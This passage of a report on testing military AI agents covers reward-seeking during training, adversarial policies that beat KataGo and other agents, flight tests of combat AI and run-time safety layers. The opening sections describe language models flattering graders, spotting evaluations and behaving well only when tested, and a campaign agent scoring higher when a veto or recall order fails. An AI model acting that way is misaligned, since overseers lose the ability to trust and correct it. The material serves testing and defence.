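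One explanation for the growth is that working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, whereas most tricks help in only one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each rewarded attempt makes a habit 1% stronger. Over 1,000 attempts at a single task, a trick specific to that task and the general habit of studying the grader would both become about 21,000 times stronger, so whichever was more common at the start would stay more common. If the 1,000 attempts were split equally among ten tasks, each specific trick would become only 2.7 times stronger, while the general habit would still become 21,000 times stronger. The general habit could therefore start out thousands of times rarer than any one trick and still end up more common.

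*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, also concludes that enough variety in training can make up for a very low starting probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues (3 December 2026), treats the subject more formally. It sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The team checked the framework on several models and training methods, but the prediction about variety still needs a direct test at the scale of a leading model.

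### Which military agents this could affect

Varied training is usually good for a combat agent, and the argument about reward-seeking is not a reason to avoid it for a dogfighting policy. Changing the opponents or starting positions doesn't change how the fight is scored, so there is no grader to study beyond the fight itself. Højmark and colleagues also reserve the term reward-seeking for systems that represent their grader and act on beliefs about it, which a network that receives only flight data has no apparent way to do. Testers of such agents should concentrate on the simulator's physics, the rules and what the score leaves out.

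An agent that commands a simulated campaign needs a further check, because its world may include supply lines, communications and perhaps its own chain of command. Seizing supplies is ordinary good play in such a game. The tester should list everything in the simulator that can restrain the agent, such as a veto, a ceasefire or a recall order, and measure whether the agent's score rises when each one fails. If it does, training can reinforce the behaviour in Hamilton's story, even if the agent doesn't seek power in general.

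The results on language models are most relevant to military systems built from language models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. A model that drafts plans for a commander and learns from which drafts the commander prefers is in roughly the same position as the models that wrote sales pitches. Its developers should check its factual claims against the underlying reports before and after training, because a rising approval rate could mean that the plans are better or that they are more flattering.

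Testing such a model for reward-seeking is difficult, since it may behave well during an evaluation because it expects the evaluators to reward good behaviour. Telling the model what its grader prefers doesn't solve this. Højmark and colleagues show cases in which models, including GPT-5.5, recognised the stated preference as a test and sided with the user. The researchers therefore used training to plant beliefs about what the grader prefers. A military buyer who wanted to repeat the test would need permission to retrain a copy of the model, not just access to the finished product.

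## Testing whether a new opponent can break the agent

Recordings of past fights can't show a mistake that no opponent has yet provoked. To look for one, a tester can freeze the finished agent, train a new opponent solely to beat it, and report how often that opponent wins and how much computing power its training took. An opponent trained this way is called an *adversarial policy*. Researchers have used one to beat a superhuman program at the board game Go in more than 97% of games.

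### What exploitability measures

As before, u(π, b) is the average score of policy π against enemy policy b. Write v for the average score when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of π is

e(π) = v − min_b u(π, b),

where the minimum runs over every policy the enemy could use. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an enemy who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The same player breaks even against anyone who chooses at random. A tournament full of random players would therefore rate it as highly as a perfect player.

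Calculating exactly how an agent would score against its worst possible opponent means working through every line of play, which is impossible in a large game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed training an opponent to approximate the worst one, and found that in small games the result converged to the exact answer.

An agent's true exploitability is at least as high as the value measured with any opponent the tester trains. In an even game without draws, an attacker that wins a share w of its games scores 2w − 1, so a 97% win rate means exploitability is at least 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible. A failed attack proves much less, since a better attacker might have succeeded. For this reason, *VGC-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that play competitive Pokémon, suggests repeating the attack.

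Attacking a frozen agent is easier than training the agent was, because the attacker's opponent never changes. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) consider a frozen target realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop training it so that it can't develop new faults.

The amount of computing power used to train the attacker matters because a rival with enough of it can beat almost any agent by training a better one. An attack suggests a specific weakness instead if it takes little computing power or if the attacker plays badly against everyone else. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for a loop in which the attacker beats the agent, the agent beats an ordinary player, and the ordinary player beats the attacker.

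### Three hundred fights without a loss

An agent with a 1% chance of losing each fight has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 independent fights unbeaten. An unbeaten run of 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the agent's loss rate is below about 1%.

That figure applies only to the mix of opponents in the test. Suppose one tactic in a thousand beats the agent every time. If 300 opponents each choose a tactic at random, there is a 74% chance that none of them picks it. The agent loses to such opponents only 0.1% of the time, but an enemy who discovers the tactic will use it in every fight and win them all.

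In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) found a large gap of this kind in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves without looking ahead. Rubin built a rival that plans its whole turn and considers the opponent's reply. One version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two would have looked about equal in a tournament. Attackers trained against frozen copies of the agents won 90.1% of their games against ByteRL, but only 61.9% and 69.3% against two configurations of the planner.

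The planner's settings differed between the two kinds of test. When it faced the attackers, it knew its opponent's list of cards, which may have helped it.

### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play against random older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. The attacker, playing as the blocker, stopped it 86% of the time after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It did this by falling to the ground in a contorted position, and it never stood up.

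The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, but it did worse against a normal blocker, which stopped it 78% of the time. The attacker had evidently been winning by affecting what the runner saw rather than by physically getting in its way. Looking unfamiliar wasn't enough by itself, because blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of the time.

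The attack didn't always work. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents beat them.

Retraining the runner against its attacker fixed that weakness. But when the researchers ran the attack again, they got a new attacker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically obstructing it.

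These robots were clumsy by human standards, so it was reasonable to hope that a much more skilled agent would not have this kind of weakness. Go was a good game for testing this.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program usually combines these outputs with a search through possible continuations. *Visits* are roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The network learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computation on one Nvidia V100 processor.

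The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but couldn't read the network's weights. The attacker's own network started with random weights. Full-strength KataGo would have beaten it easily, so the team first trained it against an early version and switched to a stronger one each time the attacker won often enough. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the team wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

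After 20 processor-days of training, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, the first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

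The team then ran the same attack on the patched program and got an attacker with a completely different strategy. It won all 1,048 games against patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Training the attacker took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of what KataGo had used. That would take just over three weeks on a hundred processors.

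More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting where a single move can take over an hour on a high-end home computer. Yet human amateurs beat both attackers.

The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. A safety monitor that relied on the agent's own confidence would therefore have raised no alarm. Gleave's and Wang's teams both saw unusual activity inside the victims' networks, which might be a better warning sign, but neither team built an alarm that used it.

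People can use the ring tactic too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited the weakness before.

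### Three defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it recovered to winning 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: later versions of KataGo that had practised on ring positions for longer, nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new Go program built on a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network. The table shows how new attackers did against each.

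| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | Gets the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (newer version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | An elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same elongated ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
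| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence most closely resembles what a careful military developer might do. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved defender. With a modest amount of search, each defender could usually beat every attacker it had met so far, so by the project's own records the defence was working.

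The team then trained a new attacker that had never met the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The same attacker won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. The attacker from the ninth round did better against heavy search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but training it took 26% of the computing power used to train the defender.

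A failed attack can also mislead a tester. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against their defenders. Someone who tested the fifth defender against only the fifth attacker might have approved it. But the final attacker beat all the defenders, so Tseng and colleagues think the three weak attackers had got stuck during training. A tester should run several attacks from different starting points before treating an agent's survival as evidence that it is robust.

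Researchers still don't know why KataGo misjudges rings. Its developer suggested that its type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, had learned a local test of whether a group is safe, and that the test fails on large rings. The vision transformer provided a check on this explanation because it processes the board differently. It reached professional strength but still lost to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. An opponent that chooses moves exactly as the agent does may never create the positions that would reveal the mistake. Similarly, the fighting-game agents never learned to defend against an attack that none of them used.

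KataGo's developers also released their first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026. They describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones. The earlier models were vulnerable to attack despite their strength, and nobody seems to have published an attack on the new ones.

Still, the defences made KataGo harder to attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind much of this work, emphasises that attackers needed more computing power than they did against undefended KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that doesn't adapt takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually stop new ones too. The obstacle is the computing power needed to produce those attacks. In the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders.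 For language models, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training attackers and defenders together made OpenAI's models more robust, although the problem "remains far from solved".

Tseng's team also proposes letting the agent keep learning while an enemy learns to exploit it. This would be awkward in a weapon, because the version in the field would soon differ from the one officials had approved.

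### Street Fighter and poker

KataGo trained mostly against itself, and both Go teams suggest that training against a population of opponents might work better. The 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning* tested this on Street Fighter by freezing the highest-rated agent from each training method and training attackers against it until they stopped improving. In each pair of figures, the first is for the agent playing on the left of the screen and the second is for the agent playing on the right.

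| Training method | Best rating | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponents only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Plain self-play | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| League | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training made agents slightly harder to exploit than training against the game's built-in opponents. But plain self-play did about as well on this measure with a fraction of the training, even though its agents were rated hundreds of points lower. The league agents' higher ratings therefore came with almost no extra protection against a dedicated attacker. Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, staying in a defensive posture and timing low kicks.

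The results from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, are more encouraging for self-play. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive versions of an agent called Solly. Their gains shrank as Solly's self-play went on, to about 0.25 units per round against the later versions. Part of the drop may be because these attackers weren't good enough to find Solly's subtler mistakes. Even that would be good for a defender, since a real enemy would have the same difficulty.

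Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker that removes some of the agent's legal actions, such as the option to raise in poker, instead of playing against it. The attacker learns which removals hurt the agent most. In the largest version of a simplified poker game, with 5,531 situations in which the agent might have to decide, the agent normally lost 0.09 units per hand. Removing actions at random increased the loss to 0.63, and the trained attacker increased it to 3.00. In a smaller version, further training with the actions missing didn't restore the agent's performance.

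When an action was removed mattered more than which action it was. In a simple chase game on a grid, the agent did just as well when it could never move up, because it found another route. But when the attacker could choose which move to block in each position, the agent's average score fell from 0.70 to −0.58.

A perfect player would also do worse if it lost its best move at every critical moment, so this weakness isn't peculiar to self-play. Kujur's attacker was also unusually powerful because it could see the agent's private cards. When it saw only public information, it did less damage, though still more than random removal. In combat, a similar attacker might jam a data link just as the agent needs it, or damage a control surface. Testing with the jammer on throughout would miss this weakness, because an agent that copes with constant jamming may still fail when the jamming is well timed.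 The tester should let the attacker learn when to jam.

### How far Go carries over to combat

An enemy air force would find some of these attacks hard to repeat. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) notes that most earlier research assumes an attacker who can practise against the victim, sees the full situation, and faces a victim that never changes. A combat agent that no longer learns meets the last condition. The other two are less certain, because the developer won't hand out copies to practise against and radar gives an incomplete picture.

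Secrecy offers only partial protection, however, because drones crash and enemies recover them. Encryption might prevent an enemy from running the captured software, but a developer shouldn't assume it always will.

An enemy could also practise on a similar agent. The ring attacker, which loses to amateurs, had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. People did far better with ring attacks because they understood the idea and could adapt it. They have since beaten several other programs this way, including FineArt, whose code isn't public. An air force could similarly train its own agent with published methods, find attacks that beat it, and teach its pilots to try them on the enemy's agent. This would work only if the two agents shared a weakness, and nobody has shown how often separately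 trained combat agents do.

Combat also makes an agent harder to attack in some ways. A Go attacker can spend hundreds of moves preparing a trap, on a board with no wind or sensor noise. The attacker can also lose practice games without consequence, while a pilot whose trick fails may not get another try.

Go should have been an easy game to defend, because its rules are fixed, each side has a limited choice of moves, and the program was far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly for these reasons. An aircraft can move in many more ways, and Gleave and colleagues found that victims became easier to attack as they received more information about their opponent.

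Dogfighting agents also have little time to search ahead, which probably favours the attacker. Looking ahead made agents harder to exploit in both Go and Legends of Code and Magic, but a dogfighting agent has to set its controls ten or fifty times a second. Falco's lead developer told Aviation Week that the agent didn't predict where the other aircraft would go. In this respect, it was more like KataGo without search, the version that lost every game to the ring attacker.

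A particular combat agent may not have an equivalent of the ring, but a buyer can't infer that from a high win rate, even a superhuman one.

### What testers have tried on combat agents

No public study seems to have trained a new attacker against a frozen air-combat agent in this way and reported how often it won and how much training it needed. The nearest published tests put the agent against people, as in Banger's and Ace's fights against Falco, or against hand-written opponents.

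*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tested a simulated drone fighter against eight variants of a scripted opponent, using 400 random starting positions. The agent came out ahead against all eight, but its performance dropped sharply in some conditions. The opponent's protection against flying too low made the most difference because, according to the paper, the agent had learned to exploit it. Some of the agent's apparent skill therefore depended on the enemy having the same weakness as its training partner. Testing against variants of one script can reveal this kind of dependence, but it is not a search for the agent's own weaknesses, which an opponent trained to beat it would carry out.

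The US military is starting to test AI systems against deliberate attacks more generally. DARPA's *SABER* programme is setting up a team to attack AI-enabled ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. The agency says the security risks of such systems in real operations "remain largely unknown", and that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks, including model theft, in those conditions. AFCEA, a defence association, reports that the first stage of exercises uses unmanned ground vehicles. Kitware (2026), one of the contractors, announced a two-year contract in May 2026, so its part of the work should continue into 2028.

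SABER covers attacks on cameras, other sensors and computer networks, so it may not include opponents trained to out-fly a policy. But a test with such opponents could use part of SABER's design. According to DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the attackers will receive different amounts of information about the system, to show how much their access matters. For a dogfighting agent, one attacker might get only recordings of its fights, a second a similar agent to practise on, and a third an exact copy. Keeping the software secret would be a good defence if only the third attacker succeeded, but a poor one if the second did nearly as well.

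The same method can test restraint if the tester changes the attacker's reward. The tester could give the attacker a point whenever the agent crosses a border, whether or not the attacker wins the fight. Training would then favor attacks that cause crossings. These attacks could often succeed even against an agent that no opponent can beat.

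## Moving to real aircraft and enforcing limits in flight

An agent that crosses a border or tears off a wing in a simulator can start again a second later, but in a real aircraft it can't. It can also fail in real flight without any enemy action because the real world differs from the simulated one it trained in. This difference is called the *simulator gap*. Since 2022, air forces and manufacturers have flown combat agents on full-sized fighters, partly to find out how large this gap is. They have also flown separate software that overrides whoever is flying when the aircraft nears a limit.

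### Where the gap comes from

A policy learns how one simulated aircraft responds to its controls. Suppose a real aircraft is turning its nose at 20 degrees per second, and its controls react a tenth of a second later than the simulator's did. The nose will be two degrees from where it would have been in the simulator. The gun cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials extended one degree either side of the nose, so this delay alone could turn hits into misses.

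Competition can make the problem worse by rewarding manoeuvres that, like the hide-and-seek agents' box surfing, work only in the simulator.

A simulator can also leave out a limit altogether. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron managed Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that included the 2020 contest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, he said ACE's agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added those rules before the first live flights.

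The omission could have helped the agents a lot, though how much it did isn't public. In a level turn at 700 feet per second, an aircraft changes direction by about 24 degrees per second at 9 g and about 32 degrees per second at 12 g. An agent free to pull 12 g would soon get behind a pilot who stops at 9 g, and it would come to depend on a turn that the real aircraft might not survive.

### The X-62A flights

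DARPA skipped a planned stage of tests on smaller aircraft, saving a year or more, and went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December, including some for its own programme. The agents flew a real aircraft against simulated opponents. DARPA's agents dogfought at close range, and the laboratory's fought from beyond visual range. Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the differences or give their size.

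Engineers could also switch from one team's software to another's in minutes, and the laboratory's team could use flight data to revise an agent and fly the new version within hours.

In 2023, the X-62A began fighting real opponents, F-16s flown by human pilots. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The agents flew defensively at first and later flew nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2, which would be odd for a turning fight, so both figures are probably closing speeds. At 1,200 miles per hour, the aircraft would close a 2,000-foot gap in a little over one second. That gap is four times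 the 500-foot separation that Air Force pilots must keep in training, and Falco sometimes closed to 100 feet in simulation.

The number 21 also means different things in the two accounts. Kohler gives it as the total, while the magazine says there were 21 missions before the dogfights began.

### What the safety pilots' record shows

Pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent at any moment. Hefron said they never had to take control from it during the preparatory flights, and Kohler reports that they never used the safety switch during the dogfights.

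The 21 flights are good evidence that the agents weren't very unsafe, but they are too few to show that the failure rate was low. An agent that failed on 13% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 21 in a row without a failure. The teams also changed the software throughout, so no single agent flew all 21.

The X-62A had automatic safeguards as well as pilots. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the aircraft confines experiments to part of the range of speeds and manoeuvres that an F-16 can fly. If it goes outside those limits, automatic "safety trips" turn off the experimental software and restore normal F-16 handling. A flight in which no pilot intervened could still have included a trip, and neither Kohler nor the magazine gives the number of trips.

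Hefron declined to give the results of the dogfights because they are classified. Nobody outside the programme can therefore compare an agent's win rate in the air with its win rate in simulation against the same pilots, which would be the most direct measure of the simulator gap. As a result, the flights add some public evidence about the agents' dependability but almost none about whether an enemy could exploit them.

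### Replacing simulated information with sensors

The X-62A's agents had perfect information, as Falco did in 2020. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the agent received the opponent's position and motion as data, fewer than 100 numbers, instead of working them out from sensors. Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes that real radar can give the wrong range and speed, warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and infrared cameras lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky. The X-62A flights also left out electronic attack and opponents that don't share their data.

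Later flights have replaced more of the simulation:

| Flights | Opponent | Source of the agent's information about it |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated | Simulation |
| X-62A, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data supplied directly |
| Gripen E, June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | The aircraft's own sensors |
| X-62A, 2026 | Live T-38 jet | Infrared sensor |

The last row comes from HAVE HEAT, a project the Test Pilot School carried out in April 2026, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes what appears to be the same series of tests, with 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. An infrared pod tracked the T-38, and the agent used the pod's data to fly into position. The company doesn't say whether the T-38 tried to escape. Intercepting an aircraft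 that flies predictably tests the link between sensor and agent, but it is much easier than fighting one that tries to avoid detection.

### Who is flying such agents in late 2026

The Gripen flights are the clearest public case of an agent trained by self-play flying a front-line fighter. The German defence company Helsing (2025) says its agent Centaur uses self-play reinforcement learning. Sprenger (2025) reports in *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* that engineers had Centaur compete against itself in a Gripen simulator for what the company counts as 50 years of pilot experience. Centaur then flew three times over the Baltic Sea. On the third flight, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, it manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen D and cued the pilot in its own aircraft to fire.

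Executives called this the first time an AI had controlled such manoeuvres in the real world. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents had flown long-range engagements in 2022, but only against a simulated enemy, so the new element was the real opponent.

Saab has since trained its own agent and flown it on the Gripen E, as Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* describes. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects operational testing or use within months.

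Helsing plans to fly an uncrewed jet in 2027. In September 2026 its Centaur AI beat two experienced pilots several times in simulation, according to dpa-AFX's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten*. Helsing said that software now generates the terrain, weather and enemy aircraft in its simulations, so they no longer depend on real recordings, and that this cuts decades of training to minutes or hours. Faster training doesn't narrow the gap between simulation and real flight, and dropping the recordings could widen it unless Helsing keeps checking the generated conditions against real flights.

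The United States can now use fighters other than the X-62A for this work. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an F-16 converted under the VENOM programme, which adds an autonomy kit to standard aircraft without changing their core software. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use these aircraft for long-range combat involving several aircraft. Its outgoing manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents will perform and whether people can trust them in the confusion of modern war.

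The Air Force's uncrewed wingmen are closer to service, but less is publicly known about how their software was trained. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A, and both won production contracts in June 2026. In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, which its software turned into manoeuvres. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor details of the software. It also reports that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) reports that the YFQ-44A first fired a live missile in July, and that the YFQ-42A first did so in November, at a digital target.

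Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the YFQ-44A has also flown with two autonomy systems during a single flight. One was Hivemind, from Shield AI, whose agents had flown on the X-62A. A company with experience of combat agents therefore now supplies software for the wingmen, but this doesn't establish whether the wingmen fly policies trained by competition.

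China may have put an AI into a real dogfight before the United States did. South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, says military team* describes a fight between two small drones, one flown by an AI and the other by a person on the ground. A paper on the test appeared in February 2023, but the team had submitted it in October 2022, before the X-62A's first AI flights. The human dived to lure the AI into the ground, much as Banger had tried to do with Falco, but the AI waited above for the drone to pull up. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because the human couldn't shake off the AI. This was a single fight against a remote pilot, and the researchers warned that limited onboard computing power and unpredictable conditions make real flight much harder than simulation.

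The more recent *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (Indian Defense News, 2026) describes pilots practising with simulated drone wingmen. It also describes footage of the GJ-11 combat drone flying beside crewed fighters, but flying in formation is little evidence of how a drone would choose its manoeuvres in a fight.

### A layer that can overrule the agent

Flight testing alone can't show that a neural network will always respect a limit. Hobbs and colleagues note that traditional verification might need hundreds of billions of hours of testing. They study an alternative called *run-time assurance*, in which a separate safety layer monitors the aircraft and changes the controller's commands when a limit is near. Engineers then have to verify only this layer, which can be simple, and not the network. The layer is meant to prevent violations on every flight, whereas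 a penalty in the reward only makes them less frequent.

The layer can switch to a planned safety manoeuvre, then hand control back either as soon as the danger has passed or once the aircraft meets a stated condition. It can also adjust each command only as much as necessary, which Hobbs and colleagues call filtering. F-16s already carry a system of the first kind, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground.

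Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a more gradual system called Guardrails. Its designers write each limit as a *safety function* h(x), where x is the state of the aircraft. The function must never be negative. For an altitude floor,

h(x) = altitude − floor.

Several limits can share one function, because the designers can set h to the smallest of the separate margins.

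Keeping h positive now isn't enough, because an aircraft can be well above the floor and already diving too steeply to avoid it. Guardrails therefore also needs a *backup manoeuvre*, which brings the aircraft back to a safe condition, and a model that predicts how that manoeuvre would go from the present state. The lowest value that h would reach during the manoeuvre is m(x). The full definition also requires the manoeuvre to end in a state that the aircraft can safely maintain. If m(x) is at least zero, the aircraft still has an escape.

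The system then blends two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_desired + λ·u_backup.

Here u_desired comes from the pilot or agent and u_backup from the backup manoeuvre. The weight λ is close to 0 when the escape margin is large and rises to 1 when the margin runs out. Singletary and colleagues use

λ = e^(−β·max(0, m)),

where β is a number that the designers choose. A smaller β makes the layer intervene earlier.

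### Approaching an altitude floor

Suppose the floor is at 18,700 feet, and an agent holds its aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 700 feet per second. The backup manoeuvre is a wings-level pull-up at 3 g. If the speed stays constant and the aircraft responds instantly, the equations of motion that Singletary and colleagues use give a loss of 987 feet before it is level. With β set to 1/300 per foot, an invented value, the layer would act as follows:

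| Altitude (feet) | Height above floor, h | Escape margin, m | Weight on backup, λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 | 2,300 | 1,313 | 1% | 0.9 g |
| 20,300 | 1,600 | 613 | 13% | 1.1 g |
| 20,000 | 1,300 | 313 | 35% | 1.6 g |
| 19,700 | 1,000 | 13 | 96% | 2.9 g |

The agent commands about 0.87 g throughout, which is what a steady 30-degree dive requires. At 21,000 feet the aircraft pulls almost exactly that. By 20,000 feet it is pulling nearly twice the commanded g and the dive is becoming shallower, so it should approach the altitude in the last row at a gentler angle than the table assumes, with more margin left. If the agent pulls away from the floor, m grows and λ falls back towards zero.

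A 40-degree dive shows why the prediction matters. At 20,000 feet h is still 1,300, but the 3 g pull-up would need 1,683 feet, so the backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft through the floor. A harder pull could still save it, but Guardrails can use only the manoeuvre its designers chose, so it keeps the aircraft from entering that state. When m reaches zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft is controlled only by the backup manoeuvre, which by definition stays above the floor. Singletary and colleagues prove from this that an aircraft that starts with an escape available will always have one, as long as the model is right.

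### Fourteen tests with a human pilot

Guardrails flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points over five flights. An AI can fly the X-62A, but a human pilot flew all of these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits.

In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling 22,700. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. The value of λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. The drawback was that the aircraft bobbed gently near the floor while the pilot kept pushing down, as the weight shifted between the pilot's command and the backup's. A more forceful backup would reduce the bobbing but give the pilot less authority. The layer also began to act further from the floor than it needed to.

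Other tests used a *geofence*, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. The backup manoeuvre in these flights was a level turn of up to 180 degrees instead of the pull-up in the example above. When the pilot rolled hard towards the boundary, Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it. In one ten-minute test, Guardrails enforced a geofence, an altitude floor and limits on g at the same time, while the pilot repeatedly tried to break them.

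Guardrails kept its commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force sometimes went over by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the aircraft's real controls, which respond in a more complicated way than their model assumes, and suggest adding a margin or using a better model. An overshoot of this size doesn't matter at 4 g on an aircraft that can stand 9, but it shows that the gap between simulation and real flight affects the safety layer too.

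In theory, it makes little difference whether a human or a neural network supplies u_desired. Whether this holds in practice is still an open question, because a learned agent would give different commands from a test pilot and might push against a limit for a whole fight if that gave it an advantage. HAVE HOLIDAYS, another project on the X-62A in April 2026, came closer to testing this. Kohler reports that the project installed an outside developer's agent and tested "enhanced safety rules" that hold autonomous aircraft to limits set by their users, but gives no results.

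### What the guarantee assumes

Guardrails can guarantee limits on altitude and position and restrict the g that anyone commands. Each guarantee depends on a simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a single point that flies exactly where its nose is pointing, assumes no wind, and leaves control of airspeed to the pilot.

A loss of airspeed can make the model's assumptions wrong. The lift available to an aircraft is proportional to the square of its speed, so an aircraft that can just pull 3 g at 700 feet per second can pull only about 1.5 g at 500. If the model still assumed 3 g at the lower speed, it would predict that recovery from a 30-degree dive would take about 500 feet of altitude, when it would actually take about 1,750. Singletary and colleagues saw rapid losses of speed in some tests, and they propose further limits to prevent them.

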